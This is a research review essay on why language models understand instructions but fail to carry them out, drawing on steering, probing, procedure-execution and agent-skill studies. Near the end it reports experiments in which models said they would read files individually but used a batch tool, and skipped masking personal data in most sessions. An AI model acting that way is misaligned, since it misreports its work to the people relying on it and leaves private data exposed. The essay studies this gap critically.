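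However, the models relied on mostly different attention heads for instructions and demonstrations. Of the 20 most influential heads for each, seven were shared in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, as we would expect if they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt don't produce a common task representation that this method can find, though they accept that another method might find one.

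Demonstration vectors worked well in base models, while instruction vectors were much more effective after instruction tuning. In OLMo 2 7B, which has a released version from each stage of training, instruction vectors improved after supervised training on instructions and again after training on preferences, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

An instruction vector from a trained model could also steer its base version in some cases. It brought three base models close to the trained models' results, but had little or a slightly negative effect on the Llama 3.2 models. Where this worked, the base model evidently had most of what it needed to do the task but lacked an effective signal to start it.

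In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2. They copied the hidden state at the end of an instruction into a run where the model saw only the query, such as the name of an animal. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model had summarised the instruction before it read the query.

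Base models formed these summaries too. But according to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, only instruction tuning enables the summary to select the pathway through the later layers that solves the task. If so, a base model can represent the task in an instruction without using that representation to direct its computation, which is very close to a knowing-doing gap.

### Strengthening an instruction from inside

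Researchers can also try to make a model follow an instruction by changing its hidden states as it writes, which is called activation steering. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a direction for each instruction:

instruction direction = average of (hidden state with the instruction − hidden state without it)

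They averaged over many requests so that the result reflected the instruction "answer in lowercase" and not the topic of any one request. They then added this direction to the hidden states at one layer, scaled to match its usual strength when the instruction is present.

The researchers tested four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters on instructions about format, such as using JSON or a particular language. Without a written instruction, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, they complied in 60% to 90% of cases, and steering noticeably improved compliance further in two of the four models.

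The gain with a written instruction is more relevant to the knowing-doing gap, because the models already had the instruction and strengthening its internal signal still corrected some of their failures. This suggests that a model's hidden states can represent an instruction too weakly to overcome a competing tendency.

Models sometimes use words they are told to avoid. One prompt asked how to document something in a business program and added "Do not use the word step", but the response included "By following these steps". When Stolfo and colleagues computed directions from instructions like this, adding them unexpectedly made the forbidden word more likely. They had to compute the direction for including the word and subtract it. The model may therefore represent the forbidden word more strongly than the instruction to avoid it.

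Steering also slightly reduced the quality of most models' responses, and a few became repetitive or nonsensical. *SAIF* (2025), which steers with a different kind of internal feature, reports that outputs sometimes follow only part of an instruction, especially in complex tasks.

### A medical test of information without action

*Patches of Nonlinearity* and the steering experiments deal with information about the task. A model may also fail to act on information about a specific case. In *Interpretability without actionability*, published in March 2026, Basu and colleagues gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it to report any hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model flagged 65 of those (45.1%).

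A linear probe trained on the model's hidden states did much better, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 98.2%. This means the probe has a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUROC and the share of hazards the model caught, but these measure different things. AUROC depends only on how well the probe ranks the cases, while the share of hazards caught also depends on how readily the model flags a case as hazardous. Overall accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of all cases correctly, compared with 70% for the model's answers.

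The scoring also made the model look worse than it was. A program searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the prompt asked the model to advise a care coordinator, so it often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Scored with a better list of phrases, the model caught 72.9% of hazards, and its misses fell from 79 to 39.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses by changing the models' internal states. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down. These are the main results, with the original list of phrases:

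| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off hazard-related concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turning off random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying hazard-related features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
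| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling's hazard-related concepts was no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features that are easier to interpret. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the level typical of correctly detected hazards changed nothing.

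Steering at layers 22 and 23 pushed the hidden states from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. The best version corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the correct detections. These figures cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether steering caused more false alarms. At strength 5, a random direction did worse than the chosen one, but the researchers didn't test a random direction at the highest strength.

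Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers may compensate for a change to a single layer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* makes this more plausible, because copying an instruction's hidden states at two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying each alone. Intervening on the autoencoder features changed nothing, but neither did intervening on random features, so the intervention may have been too weak.

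### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe on the correct labels, so it may learn to read a pattern that no later part of the model responds to.

The pattern in the triage study may not have been mainly medical. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished these two sources would reach an AUROC of about 83% and classify 80% of cases correctly. The probe did better, so it must have detected more than the source. But it already scored 96% at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, so much of the signal probably came from word choice. Testing the probe on the physician's cases alone would give better evidence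 of what the model had computed about the danger.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Function vectors pass this test, since adding one makes the model perform the corresponding task. Changing the hazard information had only a weak effect on behaviour. The model may still use this information, since the researchers may have changed the wrong layer or too few layers at once.

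Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, found a signal in models' hidden states that predicted whether a model would follow an instruction and had some influence on whether it did. They combined five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with 100 writing tasks. They then trained probes on the hidden states just before a response to predict whether the model would comply. On new tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 74% to 88% in four models with up to 13 billion parameters.

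Steering along the direction that the probe had found raised compliance by only 2 to 6 points, but random directions lowered it, so the direction had some influence on behaviour. Further tests linked it more to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task, which may help explain why rewording a prompt can work. The word "know" in the title is a little misleading, though, because a hidden state can predict failure without representing it.

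The probes also performed close to chance on types of instruction they had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 50% to 56%, and training them on more types didn't help. Heo and colleagues found signals for following particular types of instruction, but no general signal for following instructions.

Newer models may be harder to read in this way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. At its high reasoning setting, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of only 64%, while a more flexible probe reached 76%. Some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe could no longer extract.

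*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tried to link probe accuracy directly to action in a robot model. It measured how well probes could identify the object of an instruction from the model's first view of the scene. The model was more likely to carry out the instruction when the probes were more accurate, but with only 15 scenes the link was not statistically significant.

### Does explaining run on a separate pathway from doing?

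Zhang offers a broader explanation in *Comprehension Without Competence*. Training a model to predict text teaches it to continue both an explanation of multiplication and "56 × 76 =". But Zhang argues that nothing in this training makes the explanation guide the calculation. The two abilities develop as separate pathways, a separation Zhang calls "computational split-brain syndrome".

Two further claims explain why the calculation itself goes wrong. The first is that a model's representation of a number mixes the number's many uses. For example, Llama 2 7B continued "9.11 is a" with words like "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with words like "number" and "decimal". The second is that feed-forward networks can't multiply exactly, so they store the results of familiar calculations instead.

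To test for separate pathways, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation of the method, an equation with its answer, and a sentence reporting the same result in words. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of the explanations clustered together, away from the equations and worded results, which were closer to each other.

This is weak evidence for the claim. Explanations of arithmetic use different words from equations, so we would expect their representations to differ even if the same components processed both. The model also wasn't calculating anything, because the equations already contained the answers. Even if two kinds of text have distant representations, attention heads can still carry information between them. A stronger test would disable the components that matter most for explaining a method and see whether the model can still carry it out.

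The research on how Claude adds 36 and 59 is better evidence for separate mechanisms because it traced an actual calculation and found a method that differed from Claude's description. But separate mechanisms can influence each other. The function vector and OLMo 2 results show that an instruction can change how a model processes a query, at least when the answer is a single word. Zhang's account is more plausible for multi-step calculations, where describing the method may do little to make each step accurate. Zhang predicts that the separation will persist in reasoning models, but did not test any.

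### What each account predicts

If the task signal is too weak, instruction-following training that strengthens it should reduce task substitution, with the largest gains on tasks the model can already do from demonstrations. If the signal is present but doesn't select the right pathway, as *Patches of Nonlinearity* suggests for base models, rewording the prompt should help much less than instruction tuning. The probes' failure on new types of instruction hints that gains from either remedy may not carry over from one type to another, although a model may be able to learn what a probe can't detect.

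If a model has information about a case but doesn't use it, the most useful instruction would make it write that information down. A triage prompt could ask for a list of danger signs before the recommendation, so the model could refer to the list while writing its advice. Telling the model to be more careful might only make it raise more alarms, both true and false. If the probe mostly detected differences in wording, the model may lack the medical judgement that such an instruction is meant to bring out.

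On Zhang's account, better instruction following would change which task a model attempts but not how accurately it calculates. Accurate calculation would still require written steps or an external program. This account would be weakened if a model that was already trying to sort forty words by their last letters made fewer mistakes when only the instruction was made clearer, with no extra written steps.

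## Does a full procedure in the prompt get carried out?

Researchers can test Zhang's account by writing the whole method into the prompt. If the model still fails, a missing method can't be the reason, so the model either made a mistake while following the method or stopped following it.

### Arithmetic with every step written out

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models procedures in which every step is a single piece of arithmetic. A procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and each step combines two earlier values to make a new one. One example, with S1 = 8 and S2 = 7, is:

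1. S3 = S1 + S2
2. S4 = S3 − S2
3. S5 = S4 − S2
4. S6 = S4 − S2
5. S7 = S2 + S5

The model has to return the last value. The five steps give 15, 8, 1, 1 and 8, so the answer is 8.

The full test has 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Panda and colleagues ran it on 15 open-weight models, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with 1.1 trillion. They scored the first answer in each output. On average, the models got 63% of the 5-step procedures right but 20% of the 95-step ones.

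Accuracy also fell when steps could use values from further back. In the easiest procedures, each step uses the value from the step before. In the hardest, a step can use any of the last seven values, and average accuracy was 23.85 percentage points lower. The operations are the same, so many of the extra errors probably come from picking the wrong earlier value, although the numbers may also be harder to calculate with.

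Many of the failures were outputs with no readable answer rather than wrong sums. Between the shortest and the longest procedures, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points and accuracy fell by 43 points, so missing answers can explain at most a little over half of the decline in accuracy.

Models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points. But Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching for step labels, so they would miss work that a model did in another form. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer without writing out any steps, yet it had the highest overall accuracy, at 60%.

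Models almost never recovered after a wrong first answer. Accepting any correct answer in the output, instead of only the first, raised average accuracy by just 0.03 points. In one strange case, Mistral 7B responded to the procedure above by answering 12, working through the steps to the correct answer, 8, and then giving 12 again.

The prompt may have caused some of the failures. Panda and colleagues told the models to show every intermediate value but also to write nothing except the final answer between two tags, and no output can do both. Their example of a correctly formatted answer contained the number 42, and Olmo 3 7B gave 42 as its answer to the procedure above. Olmo and Mistral scored 2% or less overall, and their scores hardly changed with length, so most of their failures must have another cause.

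The size of the numbers is another problem. Models scored about 35 points higher on procedures that only add or subtract than on those that only multiply or divide. Repeated multiplication produced answers as large as 10^190, and an answer had to match the reference to three decimal places. A model could follow such a procedure faithfully and still get the answer wrong.

### What a long task tells us about a single step

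Long procedures are difficult partly because small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result, then

probability of getting *n* steps right = *p*^*n*

A score of 63% on five steps gives a *p* of about 0.912. If the same rate applied to every step of a longer procedure, the models would get about 0.02% of the 95-step procedures right. They got 20% right, about a thousand times as many. Starting from the 20% also fails to fit both scores, because it gives a *p* of about 0.983, which predicts 92% on five steps instead of 63%.

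An average over unlike cases falls more slowly than the formula predicts, even if models don't become more careful as procedures get longer. Suppose that half of the cases have a success rate of 99% per step and the other half 80%. The average would be 64% at five steps and 19% at 95, very close to the real figures. At 95 steps, almost all the successes would come from the stronger half. The real data certainly mix unlike cases, since overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% to 60% between models and differed greatly between operations.

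Failures unrelated to length would have a similar effect. If a third of answers failed regardless of length, perhaps because of their format, a success rate of 98.7% per step on the rest would also fit both averages.

Some steps also don't affect the answer. In the example above, no later step uses S6, so a mistake there would be harmless. Procedures with deeper look-back can contain more of these unused steps, so a model may need fewer than 95 correct steps to reach the right answer in a 95-step procedure.

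So very different success rates per step could produce the same averages. To estimate the rate per step, we would need results for a single model on a single kind of operation, where every step affects the answer. Even then, the rate might change as the model works through the task.

### When a model's own mistakes lead to more

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task with very easy steps to test whether the success rate changes. The prompt contains a dictionary in which each five-letter word stands for a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. For example, if *apple* is 12 and *chair* is −40, a model that receives *apple* and then *chair* should answer 12 and then −28. The model therefore gets all the knowledge the task requires from the dictionary and the plan from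 the words it receives.

The researchers first tested Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would produce this result, but the model did better than that on the first turn, so its success rate must have fallen later. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline doesn't just reflect earlier mistakes carried forward.

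Accuracy could be falling because the model has trouble with the growing length of the conversation, or because its earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

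Self-conditioning makes sense for a model trained to predict text, because the most plausible continuation of a list full of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same tendency helps models learn from demonstrations. A model's own mistakes can act as demonstrations of doing the task badly, and they accumulate while the original instruction stays the same.

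Larger models were much more accurate over long histories. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy fell when the researchers added errors to the history, so size did not prevent self-conditioning.

Training a model to reason before it answers seems to keep its earlier errors from lowering its later accuracy. With reasoning mode on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model produce correct answers instead of plausible continuations. The models also work on each new turn without access to their earlier reasoning, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

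Instructions helped less. Prompting models without this training to check their own answers did not eliminate self-conditioning, and neither did prompting them for chain of thought. This is evidence that a clearer instruction is not enough, at least for mistakes of this kind.

### How many steps can the best models carry out?

The compounding formula can also give the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability *s*:

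number of steps = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. If accuracy falls during the task, as it did for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the model will complete fewer steps.

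To measure this directly, Sinha and colleagues gave models a whole list of words at once and asked for the total. They searched for the longest list that each model added correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, managed over 100. The results for four commercial models were as follows, with the last column applying the compounding formula to each:

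| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Average error rate this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

GPT-5's result is far better than any in the test by Panda and colleagues, but the task is also easier. It only requires adding small numbers, and the order doesn't matter, so a model can divide the list into groups, add each group separately and combine the results. In the procedures by Panda and colleagues, a step may need the result of the previous one.

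GPT-5 is the newest commercial model in this comparison, and Panda and colleagues tested no commercial models, so neither study shows how the leading commercial models of 2026 would perform. Models released only months apart differed greatly, so the 2025 limits may no longer apply.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known test of whether a written algorithm helps is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

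A short recursive algorithm solves the Tower of Hanoi. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks onto the largest. It uses the same rule each time it moves the *n* − 1 disks. The solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

Shojaee and colleagues tested three models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. With its reasoning mode on, Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Adding the algorithm for solving the puzzle to the prompt didn't improve accuracy, and the collapse came at about the same point. They conclude that the models have trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

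Compounding errors alone do not explain such a sharp collapse. A model that solves 97% of the 31-move puzzles would solve about 78% of the 255-move ones if its success rate per move stayed the same. Accuracy fell much faster here than the formula predicts, whereas it fell more slowly than predicted in the results of Panda and colleagues.

The test is weaker evidence about instruction following than it first seems. The algorithm is famous, and Claude could recite it without help while solving a two-disk puzzle. If the models already knew the method, we would not expect a second copy to make much difference. Their failure to improve still suggests that they made mistakes in carrying out the method, not that they lacked it. The researchers also told the models only that they "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", which didn't require them to follow it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether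 they tried.

Shojaee and colleagues address the first problem with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But this algorithm is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and returns to an earlier position if it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution and keep track of every position it has tried. So the claim that the model "only needs to execute the prescribed steps" is misleading.

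### Objections and replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the collapse mostly reflects the design of the tests. The list of moves for a large tower is very long, and models sometimes cut it short on purpose. One model wrote that the pattern continued and said it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". A scoring program would count this as a failure to reason.

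However, the output limit can't have forced the models to stop at eight disks. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the models went wrong long before the end. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near its beginning. The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, in case sampling was causing errors that become more likely as outputs get longer. The collapse still occurred, and in the Tower of Hanoi it came one disk earlier.

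Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution to the 15-disk puzzle, instead of the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer would run the program. Together with the long lists of wrong moves, this looks very much like a knowing-doing gap. Running the code would be a practical remedy, but it wouldn't make the models better at following instructions.

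In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of output length more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current disk positions before each new request. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, performance was worse, with problems starting at only four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

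These results make it unlikely that output length explains the whole collapse. But breaking the task up this way can introduce a new difficulty. A model that sees only the current position has to work out what comes next, instead of keeping track of its place in the algorithm as it could when writing one continuous solution.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, is plainly right. In these puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in the larger puzzles, but those with six or more pairs have no solution. In the revised version, they removed the impossible puzzles and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which requires just 11 moves.

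Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. With a boat for four, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, which takes nearly 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty on its own. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the other 99 pairs across one at a time. Every crossing is safe because everyone travels with their own agent, and the model only has to repeat the pattern. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next move depends on the arrangement of all the disks. This is closer to the look-back problem in the arithmetic test, where models also did worse when they had to keep track of more.

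### Procedures that models did carry out

Earlier experiments had gone much better, at least on smaller problems. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) taught OpenAI's Codex to add long numbers by showing it three additions worked out in great detail. The examples had answers of up to five digits, but Codex then added numbers with answers of up to 19 digits almost perfectly. When the prompt contained instructions but no worked examples, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer.

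The detail mattered because an ordinary worked example can fit several rules. In 182 + 376, only the tens column produces a carry. It does so because 8 + 7 is more than 9, but the example also fits the rule that the tens column always carries. Zhou and colleagues removed this ambiguity by writing out the reason for every carry. They also had the model copy the remaining digits at each step, so that it could always work on the last digit instead of having to find one in the middle of a number.

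Codex followed the procedure in the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues put the same kind of mistake into every step of the examples, its accuracy fell to nearly 0%. If Codex had relied only on what it had learned about addition in training, it would have kept some of its accuracy. A few irregular mistakes lowered accuracy only slightly, presumably because the correct rule was still clear from the other steps.

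This is good evidence that a prompt can change how a model carries out a task, but much of the benefit came from the demonstrations. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, relied mainly on instructions. They took 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, including methods for sorting lists and finding the shortest route through a network, and described each in numbered steps. Each prompt also included the first line of working to get the model started. They tested models on ten random problems per algorithm.

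GPT-4 solved every problem for 26 of the algorithms. Its average fell to 65.4% when the researchers replaced each algorithm's description in words with a Python program. The difference was greatest for more complicated algorithms. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, for example, finds the shortest routes between all points in a network. GPT-4 solved all ten of its problems with the description in words but none with the Python program. For insertion sort, it solved all ten with either.

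Of the experiments here, this comparison gives the most direct support for the claim that better instructions correct execution, because only the way the prompt expressed the procedure changed, while the algorithm and data stayed the same. But the description in words also included instructions to print intermediate values and replaced comparisons with explicit subtractions, so some of GPT-4's improvement may come from the extra written working. The older GPT-3.5 models gained much less, averaging about 35% with the descriptions and 26% with the programs.

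GPT-4's perfect score doesn't contradict the later failures. Zheng and colleagues kept the problems small, with nine or ten items for simple algorithms and five or fewer for complicated ones. A solution could still run to about 100 lines, but they had removed steps that models find difficult. For example, they wrote out each list item's position where possible so that the model didn't have to count. Panda and colleagues deliberately made earlier values harder to find, and most of their models were much smaller than the leading models of the time.

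On the other four algorithms, which require decimal multiplication, division or trigonometry, GPT-4 solved nothing. It still followed the instructions in order and produced an answer in the correct form. When it reached a calculation it couldn't do in a few tokens, it guessed a number and carried on as if the number were right. Zhang's account would predict this, since the description guided the order of the steps but did not make the arithmetic accurate.

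## Do models act on instructions they have understood?

A clearer instruction can correct a model's execution only if the model acts on it. But a model may understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out, and then instruction following has its own knowing-doing gap. Long arithmetic procedures are a poor test of this because every step adds another chance of error. Other researchers have asked models to make a single small change to an answer they already know.

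### Small changes to a known answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions from five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It first asked each model for the label of the correct option, such as "B". It then asked again with a different instruction, such as to print the correct answer in capitals, reverse its letters, add one to it if it is a number, or sort the incorrect options. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and a program checked whether the final answer exactly matched the expected one.

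The design can often show whether a model didn't know the answer or didn't apply the instruction. Suppose a question asks for 7 × 8, the options are 48, 54, 56 and 63, and the instruction is to add one to the correct answer, so the right response is 57. A model that responds with 56 knows the answer but hasn't applied the instruction. One that responds with 64 has applied the instruction to the wrong option, and one that responds with 63 has failed at both. Listing such responses in advance let the researchers classify about 80% of errors automatically.

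Every model did worse with the added instructions. GPT-4o chose the right label for 81% of questions without them but averaged 52% across the five categories of instruction, a relative drop of 36%. The smallest models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, dropped by about 90%. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the paper reports a drop of 41%, but its results for the five categories imply 49%.

Knowing more answers did not by itself make a model good at applying instructions. Qwen2.5 14B chose the right label almost as often as the 72B version (75% vs. 81%), but its relative drop was much larger (53% vs. 37%). The strongest models made fewer knowledge errors than the others but still made many instruction-following errors.

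Some of these errors are probably mistakes in carrying out the instruction. Reversing the letters of a word is difficult for a model that processes text in chunks of several letters, even if it understands the request. Printing the text of the answer instead of its label is much easier, and that instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4 points.

Instructions that should change nothing are more revealing. For example, if the correct answer is a word, a model told to add one to any numerical answer only has to print the word. Murthy and colleagues still found drops of 5% to 20% across models of all sizes, which difficult calculations can't explain. They published the work at a conference in May 2026, but the models date from 2024, so the sizes of the drops may be out of date.

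Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, told 20 instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions with only the label of an option. Average accuracy was 63% when the labels were numbers, 42% when they were letters and 33% when they were Roman numerals. Only the labels changed, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why accuracy varied. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference.

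The scoring was strict, since an answer like "A. Bladder" would count as wrong even if A was the correct option. Lim and Lim also compressed the models to run on one graphics card, which may have made some of them less reliable. But a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored between 79% and 80% with all three kinds of label, so models of this size can follow the instruction consistently.

### Reaching the goal and following the instruction

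Goal completion measures whether a model produces the right result, while instruction following also covers how the model produces it. Suppose a prompt tells a model to write each word's last letter beside it, then sort the words by those letters. A model that writes the correct list without the letters has reached the goal but ignored part of the instruction. If it writes all the letters and then puts one word in the wrong place, it has used the required method but produced the wrong result.

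How much credit an instruction deserves depends on whether the model followed it. If a prompt supplies a method but the model succeeds using another, the supplied method didn't correct anything. A test that measures only results won't detect this.

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. An agent skill is a set of written instructions that an agent can load into its prompt for a particular kind of work. The researchers collected about 500 skills and generated about 1,000 tasks from them. Each agent attempted each task with and without the skill, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results against two hidden lists of requirements, each worth 100 points.

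In one task, the agent had to repair a script that used an outdated command-line tool. The goal list included whether the script downloaded the right version of a model to the right folder. The instruction list included whether it used the exact new command for checking the user's identity. Some of the results were:

| Model | Instructions, without skill | Instructions, with skill | Goal, without skill | Goal, with skill |
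|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 40.1 | 59.0 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

With the skill, Kimi K2.6 was less than 6 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on goals but 28 points behind on instructions. All the models tested except two from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored above 84 on goals with the skill.

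A model's score without the skill shows how many requirements it meets by default. Opus 4.8 fell 40.2 points short of a full score without the skill and gained 28.2 of those points, or 70%, with it. Kimi K2.6 gained only 22% of its missing points. GLM 5.1 gained 69% in the same agent software, so the software alone doesn't explain Kimi's result.

These figures do not establish that Kimi understood the instructions and ignored them. Shaposhnikov and colleagues told the agents that the relevant skills were available, but did not test whether the agents understood them. Relying on a single judge is another weakness, especially as the judge was one of the models tested. The researchers also work at Tessl, whose registry supplied the list of skills.

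The goal scores suggest that following instructions can improve results. Sonnet 4.6 lost 10.2 points on goals without the skill and 3.0 with it. But skills also contain facts, such as the names of new commands, so some of this improvement may come from knowledge the model lacked. Instruction following improved most with skills about media and file processing (38 points) and least with those about testing and code quality (17 points). The researchers suggest that agents benefit more from concrete steps than from general principles.

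### Steps that models skip

A model can skip a required step and still produce a plausible result, so *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models said they would do with logs of the tools they used. In the basic task, a model had to check 50 files, and it could read them individually or use a tool that processed them all in one batch. Six models from 2024 and 2025 never read the files individually in the default version of this task. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read them individually in all ten sessions but used the batch tool every time.

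The 0% figure is hard to interpret because Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files", which doesn't rule out using a batch tool. When the request ruled out batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually, but Llama 3.3 70B read only 10% that way and GPT-4o read none. Mentioning a deadline or a senior auditor also made every model read more files individually, although neither detail specifies how to read them.

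Shin then tested other kinds of instruction:

| Task | Instruction | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reading | Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Privacy | Find personal data, mask it, then analyse | 4% | 0–12% |
| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% | 0–100% |
| Interleaved reporting | Read, report the findings, then proceed | 63% | 0–100% |
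| Audit trail | Record the reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

The privacy task gives stronger evidence of skipped steps than the file-reading task. The instruction specified the order of the steps, and the models had no batch tool to use as a shortcut, yet they skipped masking personal data in 96% of sessions.

The design of an instruction can greatly affect compliance. Interleaved reporting, which required models to report findings along the way, raised compliance from 0% to between 50% and 100% in five of the six models. Llama stayed at 0%. In another experiment, a single corrective message restored compliance in all 30 sessions that used the default wording, so these models could do what the instruction required.

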